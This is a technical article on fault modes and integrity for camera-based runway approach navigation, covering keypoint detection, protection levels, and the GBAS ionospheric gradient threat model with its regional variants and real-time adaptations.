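# Fault modes and threat models for vision-based approach navigation

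## What a camera-based approach system measures, and what integrity means

Vision-based approach navigation estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway from the images of an on-board camera. A neural network, a program that learns its task from example images, finds the runway in each image. A geometric calculation then works out the camera's position from how the runway appears.

The relevant phase of flight is the precision approach, a descent with lateral and vertical guidance. Its final segment starts about 7 nautical miles (13 km) before the runway threshold (the start of the landing surface) and ends at the decision height. At that height, the crew must see the runway environment or go around. In Category I, the least demanding class of precision approach, the decision height is 60 m (200 ft) or more.

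Aircraft usually fly this segment on the Instrument Landing System (ILS), a set of radio beams from transmitters beside the runway, or on satellite navigation with an augmentation system that supplies corrections and warnings. Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, explain why cameras have become attractive. Authorities are reducing conventional radio aids to a minimum network kept as a fallback for large satellite outages, so more approaches depend on satellite signals, which radio interference around airports can degrade or cut off. Cameras emit nothing, and jamming does not affect them. Airliners already carry cameras that help pilots on approach and while taxiing, but having them rarely changes which operations an aircraft may fly.

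### From image to position

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes a typical processing chain at Airbus. A detector scans the image and returns candidate runways, each with a bounding box, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and pixel coordinates for its keypoints. Keypoints are points with known coordinates on the ground, usually the four runway corners. A selection step keeps the highest-scoring candidate if its score passes a threshold (0.25 in the paper's tests). The last stage pairs the corners in the image with their surveyed coordinates and computes the camera's pose (its position and orientation). This stage assumes that the selected box holds the right runway.

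The detector can locate a corner more finely than one pixel. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that produces a coarse grid of scores for each corner. The network converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then takes the weighted average of the grid positions as the corner's location. It also outputs a standard deviation for the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. Training penalises it for errors that are large compared with the stated deviation, and also for stating large deviations everywhere. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) adds such uncertainties to a detector after its training and leaves its corner locations unchanged, so engineers don't have to validate those locations again. Both methods learn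 their uncertainties from a particular set of images. Valentin and colleagues warn that on images unlike that set, the network may be badly wrong and highly confident.

Computing a pose from such points is called the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem. A corner's position in the image gives the direction of a ray from the camera to the corner, but not the distance along it. Four corners at surveyed positions are enough to determine the pose, because the four rays pass through them only if the camera's position and orientation are correct. In the image, the runway looks wider as the aircraft gets closer, longer from a greater height, and skewed when the aircraft is off to one side. The whole image rotates when the aircraft rolls.

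In numbers, a pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. Each corner supplies two measurements, so four corners supply eight. The solver starts from a guess, calculates where the surveyed corners would appear in the image, and adjusts the pose until the mismatch is as small as possible:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left\| \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \right\|^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

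Here β is the pose, ŷ_k the measured pixel position of corner k, ξ_k its surveyed position, and proj the camera's projection. The matrix Σ_k is the network's uncertainty estimate for corner k, so corners with higher uncertainty get less weight. A poor initial guess can lead the solver to a wrong pose even when the measurements are perfect. The survey *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022) gives a simulated example with five error-free points.

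Four runway corners give eight measurements for six unknowns, which leaves two extra. A residual test, which checks how well the corners agree with the fitted pose, depends on those two, and losing one corner removes both. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) describes this as a weakness of corner-only systems on final approach, when corners leave the frame or something hides them, and proposes detecting lines on the runway as well.

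Distance is the hardest quantity to recover. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a camera with a 25 mm lens and 3.4 micrometre pixels, looking at a runway 50 m wide. At 2 km, the near end of the runway spans about 184 pixels. An error of one pixel in that width therefore changes the inferred distance by about 11 m, whereas a sideways error of one pixel corresponds to only 27 cm at the threshold. Orientation adds to the difficulty because, in a head-on view, a small change of pitch moves the corners in almost the same way as a change of distance. On 1,000 images from a public set of runway pictures, Theau and Ducoffe measured a median position error of about 201 m, or 5.9%. When they replaced the network's corner positions with the true ones, the error was still about 70 m. These results come from single images with no other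 sensor, so they are limited evidence about a complete aircraft system, but they show how much error the geometry contributes even when the network makes no mistake.

A complete system would combine the camera with other sensors. In the design of Thys and colleagues, a filter merges the lines of sight to the runway landmarks with data from an inertial unit and a barometric altimeter. Guidance compares the estimated position with a stored flight path. While augmented satellite navigation works, the aircraft flies the approach using a separate navigation solution that doesn't use the camera. It switches to the vision solution when that service fails.

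### What the system has to achieve

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the requirements for a navigation system on approach. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024), which describes Europe's satellite-based augmentation system, reproduces them. The European GNSS Service Centre's *EGNOS Safety of Life in force Reference Documents* page lists that issue as the current one. For Category I the figures are:

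| Requirement | Category I |
|---|---|
| Horizontal accuracy (95%) | 16 m |
| Vertical accuracy (95%) | 6 to 4 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 35 to 10 m |
| Integrity risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Time to alert | 6 s |
| Continuity risk | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s |
| Availability | 0.99 to 0.99999 |

Accuracy describes ordinary error. The horizontal position error must be no more than 16 m at least 95% of the time, and the requirement does not limit the error in the other 5%.

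Integrity is the trust that a user can place in the reported position, including the system's ability to warn the user in time when the position is unfit for use. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate, without a warning within the time to alert. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* distinguishes integrity from robustness, the usual aim in robotics. A robust system recovers from trouble and keeps delivering its best estimate. That may be wrong on an approach, because a best estimate with an unknown error can be worse than no estimate.

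Continuity is the ability to finish an operation without an unscheduled interruption, given that the system was working at the start. Availability is the proportion of time during which the system offers reliable navigation. Both trade off against integrity, because a monitor that rejects every doubtful image rarely allows misleading guidance but often leaves the aircraft with none. Cameras have poor continuity even without such a strict monitor. Thys and colleagues assume that weather makes the camera unusable on one approach in 20. Their design tolerates this because it loses guidance only if the satellite service and the camera are both unavailable.

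Thys and colleagues also trace the integrity figure back to a target of one lost aircraft per 100 million approaches. If there are ten incidents for each catastrophic accident, the budget for incidents is 1 in 10 million, and half of that is allocated to integrity. Operational analyses allow a factor of seven because crews catch some misleading guidance, which brings the limit for the whole navigation system to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. Of this, 2 × 10⁻⁷ is for errors from outside the equipment, such as a bad satellite signal or a confusing scene in front of the camera, and on-board monitoring has to keep the risk within that share. The rest covers failures of the equipment itself, which manufacturers address through design and certification. Because nobody can know in advance which solution will fly a given approach, Thys and colleagues hold the vision solution to the full 2 × 10⁻⁷ on its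 own.

### Protection levels and the two statements behind them

In flight the true error is unknown. The system therefore computes a protection level, a bound on the position error that should hold except with a stated small probability, and compares it with the alert limit. If the protection level is the smaller of the two, the system counts as available. Take a vertical alert limit of 35 m:

| True error | Protection level | Outcome |
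|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 18 m | Safe and available |
| 4 m | 50 m | Unavailable, although the position happens to be good |
| 45 m | 18 m | Hazardously misleading information |

Hazardously misleading information is a position that is wrong by more than the alert limit while the system reports it as usable. If the error exceeds the protection level but stays within the alert limit, the information is misleading but not hazardously so. For example, a true error of 25 m exceeds the bound given by a protection level of 18 m, but the aircraft is still within tolerance if the alert limit is above 25 m.

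To arrive at a number like 18 m, engineers need one statement about nominal error, the error to expect when nothing is wrong, and another about faults. Bruvik and colleagues adapt the standard satellite-navigation formula, in which each statement has its own term:

$$PL = k\,\sigma + g\,\lambda$$

The first term covers nominal error. σ is the standard deviation of the position error along one axis, calculated from the pixel uncertainties the network outputs and the viewing geometry. The multiplier k depends on how much risk the designer allots to this term. If the designer allots it half of the 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the errors follow a normal distribution, k is about 5.3, so the term is about 11 m when σ is 2 m.

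The second term covers a fault that the residual test misses. λ is the largest disagreement between corners that the test could miss with the permitted probability. The slope g converts λ into metres of position error for the worst fault the designer has assumed possible. If this term came to 7 m, the total would be the 18 m in the table.

Without some assumption about faults, the second term has no limit. A fault could move all four corners in the image exactly as if the aircraft were 50 m further left. The fitted pose would then move 50 m and still match the corners perfectly, so the residual test would not detect the fault. A 500 m shift would also pass. Bruvik and colleagues conclude that, in general, the protection level is infinite unless the designer restricts which faults can occur. The network's own uncertainty does not help, because it describes only the first kind of error.

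The ICAO rules make the same division. When the vertical alert limit is above 10 m, one accepted way to show safety close to the ground is to limit the vertical error in both nominal and degraded conditions. In nominal conditions, the probability that the error exceeds 10 m must be below 10⁻⁷ per approach. In degraded conditions, where a failure is present, the probability that it exceeds 15 m must be below 10⁻⁵, including the probability of the failure itself.

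The dangerous case in the table can arise if ordinary errors are more spread out than the network estimates, or if a fault occurs that the designer left out. Either way, the calculation gives 18 m and the display looks normal.

In their simulation, Bruvik and colleagues assume an error of one pixel in each coordinate and a fault in at most one corner. At 2 km, the protection level exceeds 700 m along the track. Across the track and in height, the protection levels are between 24 and 52 m, so at least one of the two exceeds its Category I limit. When another sensor supplies the aircraft's orientation, and the calculation treats it as exact, these two fall to about 2.5 m across the track and 6 m in height, well within the limits. The along-track value drops below 140 m, which may still be too much, because the European Union's document defines the horizontal protection level as the radius of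 a circle and so includes error along the track. The simulation uses an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵, fifty times the Category I figure, and a stricter budget would raise all these protection levels.

### Two senses of "threat model"

In navigation engineering, a threat model describes the faults that a system must withstand, with their parameters and bounds. The term is broader than in computer security, where it usually describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. A navigation threat model can include someone who transmits false satellite signals, but also a solar storm, a scratched lens or a runway with fresh paint in the wrong place. For each threat, the engineer needs to know how large an error it can cause, how often it happens and whether the monitor would detect it.

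Integrity calculations often treat natural faults as if an adversary had chosen them. Satellite augmentation follows a principle called specific risk, which GPS World describes as meeting the safety requirements even in the worst combination of circumstances that anyone could know of or foresee. Bruvik and colleagues likewise assume that a fault points in the direction that produces the largest error for the least visible disagreement between measurements. Theau and Ducoffe borrowed search techniques from security research, where they are called attacks, to look for the camera roll angle and image contrast that upset the position estimate most. These techniques did worse than trying values at random, while a search that systematically divides up the whole range did better. They tested roll angles up to 30 degrees because airliners rarely bank further in normal service. That range is part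 of what navigation engineers call the threat space, the set of parameter values that the threat model allows. The search can find the worst case within that space, but the 30-degree limit comes from knowledge of how airliners fly.

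## The ionospheric threat model in ground-based satellite augmentation

The main precedent for such a threat space comes from satellite navigation, where engineers had to set bounds on a natural hazard they had measured in only a handful of storms. The hazard arises in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. It affects the Ground-Based Augmentation System (GBAS), which guides aircraft on precision approaches at a single airport.

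### How GBAS corrects a satellite range

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from its distances, or ranges, to several satellites. It derives each range from the travel time of that satellite's radio signal. Free electrons in the ionosphere delay the signal, so the satellite seems farther away than it is.

GBAS measures this error at the airport and removes it. A ground station has at least three receivers and usually four, according to ICAO's *GBAS safety assessment guidance related to anomalous ionospheric conditions* (2023). Engineers have surveyed their positions, so the station can calculate the true range to each satellite and compare it with the measured one. It broadcasts the difference as a correction. An aircraft on approach applies the correction to its own measured range to the same satellite, which cancels any error the two measurements share.

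The ionospheric delay cancels only if it is nearly the same at the station and the aircraft, as it is on normal days. *Ionospheric Threat Mitigation by Geometry Screening in Ground-Based Augmentation Systems* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2011) gives a typical change of 1 to 5 mm per kilometre of separation. The station broadcasts a standard deviation for this change, called σvig ("vertical ionospheric gradient"). In the United States, 4 mm/km is a cautious value. The aircraft's receiver uses σvig in the part of the protection level that covers nominal error.

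With a much steeper gradient, the station's correction is still accurate for the airport, but the aircraft's signal has crossed a part of the ionosphere with a different delay. The difference remains as an error in the aircraft's range. The receiver still calculates its protection level from a gradient of a few millimetres per kilometre, so the protection level stays small and the pilot gets no warning.

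ICAO sets the boundary between nominal and anomalous gradients at six times the broadcast σvig, after a conversion that depends on the satellite's elevation angle. For a satellite directly overhead and a σvig of 4 mm/km, the boundary is 24 mm/km. The protection level has to cover gradients up to this boundary, and the designers of the ground station need a threat model for larger ones. The factor of six is close to the multiplier of 5.85 that the aircraft's receiver applies to its combined standard deviation to reach a probability of 10⁻⁷.

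### The storms of 2000 and 2003

GBAS engineers did not know that they needed a threat model for the ionosphere until 2002, when researchers analysed data from a storm on 6 and 7 April 2000. The data came from the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), a network of reference receivers that supplies corrections across North America. Lee and colleagues report that the researchers found gradients of up to 320 mm/km, about 80 times the usual standard deviation, and that this was a major surprise.

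More severe storms followed in October and November 2003. *A Validated Solution for the Threat of Ionosphere Spatial Anomalies* (Pullen, Lee and colleagues, 2006) describes the worst day, 20 November. Seven neighbouring receivers in northern Ohio and southern Michigan recorded a band of very high delay with steep edges, which moved roughly west-south-west at about 200 m/s. Only four of the ten storm days the paper lists had gradients severe enough to endanger a Category I approach, all in those two months.

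### The wedge model

From these few days the researchers built a simple geometric model. Delay is low on one side of a straight front and high on the other, and rises at a constant rate in between, like a ramp. The front has no ends and moves at constant speed. Four numbers describe it: the slope g, the width of the ramp w, the speed over the ground v, and the total change in delay D. Three of them are linked:

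$$D = w \times g$$

A slope of 300 mm/km over a width of 100 km, for example, gives a total change of 30 m.

Pullen and colleagues acknowledge that real fronts curve and bend back and forth, but they kept the straight line because no system could defend against a front that could bend in any way. For the same reason, a camera's protection level has no limit if any fault is possible. The straight front is based partly on observation and is partly a restriction that makes the calculation possible.

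The 2006 bounds for the continental United States allow slopes of up to 330 mm/km, widths of 25 to 200 km, speeds of up to 750 m/s and a total change in delay of up to 50 m. The slope limit drops to 125 mm/km for fronts slower than 90 m/s and to 150 mm/km for satellites less than 12 degrees above the horizon. The later version, which Lee and colleagues use, keeps the limits on width, speed and total change in delay. It raises the slope limit to 375 mm/km for satellites below 15 degrees and 425 mm/km for those above 65 degrees, increasing linearly in between.

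The total delay has its own limit, so the threat space excludes some combinations of individually permitted values. For example, a slope of 350 mm/km and a width of 200 km are each within bounds for most satellites, but together they would change the delay by 70 m, which exceeds the limit of 50 m. A front with that slope can be at most 143 km wide.

### Separating real gradients from false ones

Most of the steep gradients in the raw data were not real. The measured delay can jump suddenly when a receiver briefly loses a satellite's signal or has a calibration error. When an analyst compares that receiver with its neighbour, the jump looks like a steep gradient.

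Pullen and colleagues describe two ways of computing each gradient. The first used signals on two frequencies, which the ionosphere delays by different amounts, and calculated the delay from the difference. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory processed these data, and software then removed measurements that looked like receiver errors. The second used one frequency and compared the signal's code, the timing pattern that the satellite transmits, with its carrier, the radio wave that carries it. Experts and graduate students at Stanford University then examined the remaining cases by hand and compared the two results.

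The bounds of the 2006 model are straight lines drawn around all the confirmed gradients, plotted against front speed, including the outer ends of their error bars. For the later version, *Long-term ionospheric anomaly monitoring for ground based augmentation systems* (Jung and Lee, 2012) reports maximum observed gradients of 412 mm/km for satellites at high elevation and 360 mm/km for those at low elevation. The bounds are 425 and 375 mm/km, which leaves a margin of 13 to 15 mm/km. This margin covers errors in measuring past storms but does not allow for a storm much worse than those on record.

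Both maximum slopes come from 20 November 2003. The 2006 data set already included that day, but the bounds set that year were only 330 mm/km for high satellites and 150 mm/km for low ones. Engineers found the steeper slopes only after further analysis of the recordings they already had. Screening probably makes such misses more likely, since a filter strict enough to remove every false gradient can also remove a real one.

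Jung and Lee name two other weaknesses in the US model. It rests on a small number of severe events whose probability is hard to determine. Its data also come from receivers 40 to 100 km apart, whereas an aircraft at the Category I decision height is no more than 5 to 10 km from the GBAS station. A pair of distant receivers measures the average slope between them, so it could miss a short, steep section.

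### From a gradient to a range error

The aircraft's distance from the station explains only part of the error. GBAS receivers also smooth the noisy code measurements with the much less noisy carrier, using a filter with a time constant of 100 seconds. The ionosphere delays the code and advances the carrier by the same amount, so when the delay changes, the gap between them changes twice as fast, and the filter lags behind. This lag adds the same error as placing the aircraft further from the station by twice the distance it flies in 100 seconds.

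Lee and colleagues give the range error ε for a front that the ground station does not detect as

$$\varepsilon = g \, (x + 2 \tau v_{air})$$

where x is the distance between aircraft and station, τ the filter's time constant and v_air the aircraft's speed. With the steepest slope in the US model, an aircraft 6 km from the station and a speed of 70 m/s, the result is

$$0.425 \ \text{m/km} \times (6 \ \text{km} + 2 \times 100 \ \text{s} \times 0.07 \ \text{km/s}) = 8.5 \ \text{m}$$

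The real separation of 6 km contributes about 2.5 m of this error and the filter about 6 m. A normal gradient of 4 mm/km would produce 8 cm under the same conditions.

An error of 8.5 m in one range can become a larger error in height. The receiver combines all the ranges into a position, and the arrangement of the satellites determines how much each range error affects the height. Suppose a poor arrangement multiplies the 8.5 m error by 2.5, and the same front causes a 4 m error on a second satellite, which is multiplied by 2. If the two effects add up, the height is wrong by about 29 m.

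### Why the ground station can miss a front

A GBAS ground station compares code and carrier measurements for each satellite. If the two drift apart quickly, the ionospheric delay is changing and the station excludes the satellite. Pullen and colleagues put the alarm threshold at a drift of about 2.3 cm/s. At 4 cm/s, the station is almost certain to exclude the satellite within 100 seconds.

This monitor detects changes in delay over time at the station, but the danger comes from a difference in delay between the station and the aircraft. A front normally causes both, because the ramp sweeps across the station's line of sight to the satellite. But the satellite is moving too, so the point where the line of sight crosses the ionosphere also moves. If that point and the front move at the same velocity, the station's signal keeps crossing the same part of the ramp. The delay at the station then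 stays constant and the monitor detects nothing, even though the aircraft's signal crosses a different part of the ramp and has a different delay.

Lee and colleagues divide the possibilities by the relative speed of the front and the crossing point:

- At low relative speed, the monitor may miss the front and the formula above gives the error. For a slope of 425 mm/km, this covers relative speeds of up to about 54 m/s.
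- From there to 110 m/s, the monitor catches some fronts before the error peaks, and the range error stays below 4 m.
- Above 110 m/s, the monitor almost always detects the front, and the error stays below 2.5 m.

Severe fronts are rare in the United States, and a front that also keeps pace with a satellite must be rarer still. Under the principle of specific risk, GBAS takes no credit for this rarity. The ground station always calculates as if the worst front in the threat space were present, undetected, and positioned to do the most harm. The station has no outside information that could show the ionosphere is calm.

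Pullen and colleagues report that their lead author, who worked on this assumption, found it extremely conservative to treat the worst front as certain to occur and to hit the two worst satellites at once. Using a probability instead would require an estimate of how often such fronts occur, and the record of severe storms is too short to provide one.

### Geometry screening

Since the monitor cannot exclude every dangerous front, GBAS restricts aircraft to sets of satellites for which even the worst front would be tolerable. This restriction, called geometry screening, relies on two limits. The aircraft applies the vertical alert limit, which is 10 m at the decision height. For the worst ionospheric front, the ground station allows a vertical error of up to 28.78 m, a figure based on the clearance between the approach path and obstacles.

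The ground station works through the following steps, and repeats them about once a minute as the satellites move:

1. It lists every set of satellites that an aircraft might be using. An aircraft may be missing up to two of the satellites that the station receives, so seven satellites give 29 possible sets.
2. For each set, it places the worst front on every pair of satellites in turn and records the largest vertical error.
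3. It marks the sets whose error exceeds 28.78 m.
4. It calculates the protection level that an aircraft would obtain with each marked set. If the result is below 10 m, the aircraft would accept a dangerous set.
5. It raises the broadcast σvig in small steps until the protection level of every dangerous set exceeds 10 m.

The aircraft then rejects those sets through its ordinary comparison of protection level and alert limit. This method is indirect, but airlines do not have to change receivers that authorities have already certified. However, because the station uses the broadcast σvig to make certain satellite sets unavailable, the value no longer describes the normal ionosphere.

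Lee and colleagues examine one moment with seven satellites. Of the 29 sets of satellites considered, 11 could produce an error above the limit. The normal protection level excluded only three of these. To exclude the other eight, the station had to multiply σvig by 2.58, which also removed four safe sets and left 14. Over a simulated day at Newark airport, the service was available 97.5% of the time, compared with 100% without the ionospheric threat.

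Modeling the errors more realistically recovered most of the loss. The first calculation assumed that the errors on two satellites could both be at their largest with opposite signs. A single front gives both errors the same sign, apart from a brief reversal while the smoothing filter settles, and that reversal reaches less than 20% of the full error. Lee and colleagues also considered the band of 20 November 2003, whose rising and falling edges could strike different satellites. Its leading edge had slopes of only 30 to 120 mm/km, so they allowed the opposite error to reach half of its full size, well above what the data required. With this change, only one dangerous set still passed the normal check, the multiplier fell to 1.47, and 23 sets remained. Simulated availability at Newark rose to 100% for aircraft using all the satellites in view.

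### Outside the United States

The bounds came from storms over one country at middle latitudes. Other regions had little data, so in 2006 Pullen and colleagues proposed a temporary model for those regions with a maximum slope of 400 mm/km instead of 330. They expected this to leave a large margin but warned that areas near the magnetic equator might need more caution.

In Brazil, the proposed limit was less than half of what was needed. Mirus Technology's *Effects Of Southern Hemisphere Ionospheric Activity On Global Navigation Satellite Systems* (2014) reports a maximum gradient of 850.7 mm/km, against 412 mm/km in the United States. *Equatorial Plasma Bubble Threat Parameterization to Support GBAS Operations* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2017), from the same project, examined 123 days of high ionospheric activity and identified 1,017 anomalous gradients, a significant number of which exceeded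 the US bounds.

The steep gradients also had a different cause. Over the United States, they came from extra electrons during magnetic storms. In Brazil, they came from plasma bubbles, regions with too few electrons that form near the magnetic equator after sunset and drift roughly eastward. Bubbles occur often, and without any magnetic storm. A single ramp does not describe a bubble well, because the delay falls at one edge and rises again at the other, so Brazil needed a model with a different shape as well as a higher limit. *Overbounding of Near Real-Time Estimated Ionospheric Gradient Slope in Low-Latitude Regions* (Caamano, Juan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Brazilian model, which has two ramps with a stretch of 96 to 752 km between them. The model also limits the direction of travel and applies only at night.

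An Asia-Pacific task force collected data between 2012 and 2016 and settled on a limit of 600 mm/km for the region. ICAO describes this limit as conservative but still asks for validation before anyone uses it at a particular airport. The regional model includes no limits for speed, width or total delay.

| | US, 2006 | US, later | Asia-Pacific | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum slope (mm/km) | 330 | 375 to 425 | 600 | 860 |
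| Width of ramp (km) | 25 to 200 | 25 to 200 | not defined | 22 to 454 |
| Speed (m/s) | up to 750 | up to 750 | not defined | 40 to 246 |
| Maximum change in delay (m) | 50 | 50 | not defined | 35 |
| Range error at 6 km for the steepest slope (m) | 6.6 | 8.5 | 12 | 17.2 |

The last row gives the error from an undetected front in each region, calculated with the formula for that case. The error in Brazil is twice the American one, so geometry screening has to reject far more satellite sets there. Caamano and colleagues cite an availability of about 58.3% for Category I approaches in Rio de Janeiro, below the required 99%, so a threat model wide enough to be safe can leave an airport without a usable service.

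The Brazilian limit also has weaknesses. Mirus Technology notes that the data cover three years of a solar cycle much less volatile than the one before, and that the team only cursorily reviewed the bubbles' speed and width. The adopted slope of 860 mm/km is about 1% above the largest gradient observed.

### Replacing the fixed worst case with live estimates

Accounting for how rarely extreme bubbles occur can recover availability. A 2019 proposal by Yoon and others did this and raised availability in Rio de Janeiro to 89.6%. The approach depends on a long historical record, which equatorial regions lack, and offers no protection if a future gradient is larger than any in the record.

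Caamano and colleagues propose measuring the ionosphere as it changes, using a network of receivers placed around the airport, tens to hundreds of kilometres away. When at least three receivers detect the same front, the network calculates the front's speed and direction from the delays between detections, then uses these to calculate the slope. This estimate can be too low, so the 2025 paper develops a way to add an uncertainty bound, which the true slope exceeds with a probability of 10⁻⁸.

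Caamano, Juan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Ionospheric Threat Adaptation to Increase CAT-I GBAS Availability in Equatorial Regions*, connect this network to geometry screening. For each satellite, the ground station replaces the fixed 860 mm/km with one of three values:

- If the network detects nothing, the station uses the steepest gradient that the network could have missed.
- If the network has measured a front, the station uses the estimated slope plus its uncertainty.
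- If the network has detected something but cannot yet measure it, or if several stations lose the signal, the station returns to 860 mm/km.

The first value is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing what the network fails to detect. The researchers added simulated plasma bubbles to real recordings from eight Brazilian stations, in more than 860,000 combinations, and recorded which bubbles would have reached a simulated GBAS station at Guaratinguetá airport undetected. For satellites below about 35 degrees, the network could miss gradients as steep as the full 860 mm/km. It missed some bubbles because they moved with the satellite's line of sight, which can also hide them from the monitor at the airport. It missed others because a satellite had only just risen or a station had a gap in its data.

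The researchers then compared night-time availability with the fixed model and with the network. The ranges reflect cautious and optimistic assumptions about what the network can detect:

| Conditions | Fixed worst case | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Calm night | 79.5% | 94.6 to 97.95% |
| Active nights | 59.77% | 79.83 to 84.13% |

These are large gains, but all the results are below 99%. The live method helps least when the ionosphere is dangerous. On the active nights, bubbles affected almost every satellite for about an hour and a half, and during that time the system went back to the fixed worst case for all of them.

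It also introduces new assumptions. To reach a total probability of 10⁻⁸ for missing a front, the researchers allowed six stations to miss it one time in ten each and a seventh one time in a hundred, and multiplied these figures. The multiplication is valid only if the stations miss fronts independently. A front that moves with the satellite's line of sight could be hard to detect at several stations at once, although the simulations capture part of this effect. The researchers also state that their simulations were not exhaustive and that anyone using the method in service should repeat them.

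Live measurement shortens the time during which the worst case applies, but someone still has to define the worst case in a threat model. The threat model also supplies the simulated bubbles for testing the network and the value to use when the network fails.

### Disturbances between the measurements

WAAS has a related problem on a larger scale. Its reference stations are far apart, and it estimates the delay at each point of a grid over North America by fitting a flat surface to the measurements around that point. If a disturbance lies in a gap between the measurements, the surface still fits them well and passes the usual statistical test, but the estimate for an aircraft under the disturbance is wrong. Engineers call this an undersampled threat.

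*WAAS and the Ionosphere* (2026) traces how the system has dealt with it since it entered service in July 2003. WAAS does not describe the disturbance's shape, as the wedge model does. It uses a table of the worst estimation errors in historical data, now covering 25 years. Two quantities determine which entry applies. One is the radius of the area from which the fit had to draw its measurements, which is large where they are sparse. The other describes how far the centre of the measurements lies from the grid point, which is large when they are all on one side. The broadcast error bound combines the ordinary uncertainty of the fit with the value from the table:

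$$\sigma^2_{total} = \sigma^2_{well\,sampled} + \sigma^2_{undersampled}$$

To fill the table, engineers take recordings from disturbed days, estimate the delay at places where they also have a measurement, and note the error. They also simulate other distributions of measurements to find how large the error would have been if the same disturbance had fallen in a gap between measurements. Finally, they raise entries where necessary so that the value never falls as the measurements become sparser or more lopsided. Separate detectors monitor for storms and local irregularities, and can stop the broadcast of corrections for the affected grid points.

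This kind of model needs no theory about what a disturbance looks like, but it depends heavily on the recordings and on how engineers clean them. Each WAAS station has three receivers, and the software accepts a value only if their measurements agree within set limits. Improved processing kept about 30% more data per day and recovered critical measurements from disturbed periods that the earlier version had lost. Engineers also found that a software error had left out data from six storm days, the kind of day on which the model depends. Correcting the error changed the results only slightly.

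### Keeping the model valid

Engineers have updated the WAAS threat model six times, and ICAO expects GBAS operators to keep updating theirs too. ICAO's guidance begins with collecting satellite data in the region where the station will operate, preferably near the peak of the 11-year solar cycle and in the years just after it. Analysts then use software to extract candidate values for slope, speed, width and depth. They examine the extreme cases by hand and consult ionosphere experts to confirm that large values are not caused by receiver faults. Finally, they test the model in an actual ground station to determine how it affects availability and integrity risk.

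Once the station is in service, operators must keep monitoring the ionosphere and review the threat model at least once a year. They look for events outside the model's bounds, and may reduce a bound if later data show that it was too cautious. ICAO explains that setting a bound too low endangers aircraft, while setting it too high makes the service less available.

Jung and Lee automated much of this monitoring. Their software selects days of high magnetic activity, computes the gradients between pairs of stations and flags those above a threshold. In tests it found the two worst gradients that analysts had confirmed by hand. They kept a manual check at the end because automated results "cannot be trusted by themselves". They also recommend running the software every day, since a severe gradient might occur without high magnetic activity, as with Brazil's plasma bubbles.

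Dense networks of receivers have existed only since about 2000, so the record covers little more than two solar cycles and excludes the storm of March 1989, which blacked out the province of Quebec. The most recent severe storm was on 10 and 11 May 2024. GPS World's *Analysis of geomagnetic storm shows need for mitigation during ionospheric disruptions* describes a steep north-south gradient over the United States that made GPS positions less accurate. Space.com's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* reports GPS errors of up to 70 m in the central states.

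These figures do not show whether the storm exceeded the GBAS bounds. A 70 m error in ordinary GPS use can come from a large delay that is nearly the same over a wide area, and GBAS would remove most of that. The threat model bounds the gradient, which is how much the delay changes between nearby points, so checking it requires comparing neighbouring receivers. *Ionospheric disturbances and their impact on aeronautical GNSS applications* (Saito, Yoshihara and colleagues, 2024) evaluates gradients over Japan during the May storm and two disturbances in late 2023 and compares them with the Asia-Pacific model, but the conference abstract gives no values.

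The magazine Coordinates reports that all the wide-area augmentation systems it examined performed worse during the May storm, mainly because their error bounds grew with the uncertainty about the ionosphere. The bounds are meant to grow during a disturbance, so the loss of service is not evidence that a threat model failed. It is not known whether any gradient since 2024 has exceeded the American, Asia-Pacific or Brazilian limit.

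## Where normal error ends and a fault begins for a learned detector

ICAO can separate normal from anomalous ionospheric gradients with a single threshold, six times the broadcast σvig, because a gradient is a physical quantity that two receivers can measure. Nobody has an equivalent threshold for a runway detector. Its errors come from the atmosphere, lighting, runway paint, the lens and the choice of training images, and they all appear as misplaced runway corners.

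An aircraft might be 2 km from the runway in light haze when the network places one near corner 8 pixels too far out and gives a standard deviation of 1 pixel for it. With the camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulate, a distance calculated from the runway's width alone would then be about 80 m too short. The nominal part of the protection level has to cover the 8 pixels if they count as normal error, and the fault part has to cover them if they count as a fault.

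### Three definitions of a fault

An engineer can define a fault by its cause, either a broken component or an unusual change outside the system. This definition often works for satellite navigation, where the cause may be a jump in a satellite clock or the arrival of a storm front. In the haze example, the camera and computer work as designed and haze is ordinary weather, so the error is nominal. But the error could also be blamed on a development defect, because the training set contained too few hazy images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, take three kinds of fault from dependability engineering: development faults, physical hardware faults, and faults from interaction with the system's surroundings. They point out that most faults do not correspond to any identifiable set of images. Someone looking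 at the misplaced corner often can't tell which kind of fault produced it.

Defining a fault by the network's output avoids that problem. An error is then a fault if it does not fit the distribution that the network gave. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, an error of 8 pixels or more has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so the corner is faulty whatever caused the error. An engineer can apply this rule automatically to thousands of labelled images. But the label depends as much on the network's uncertainty as on the error. If the network had given a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the same 8-pixel error would be two standard deviations and quite ordinary.

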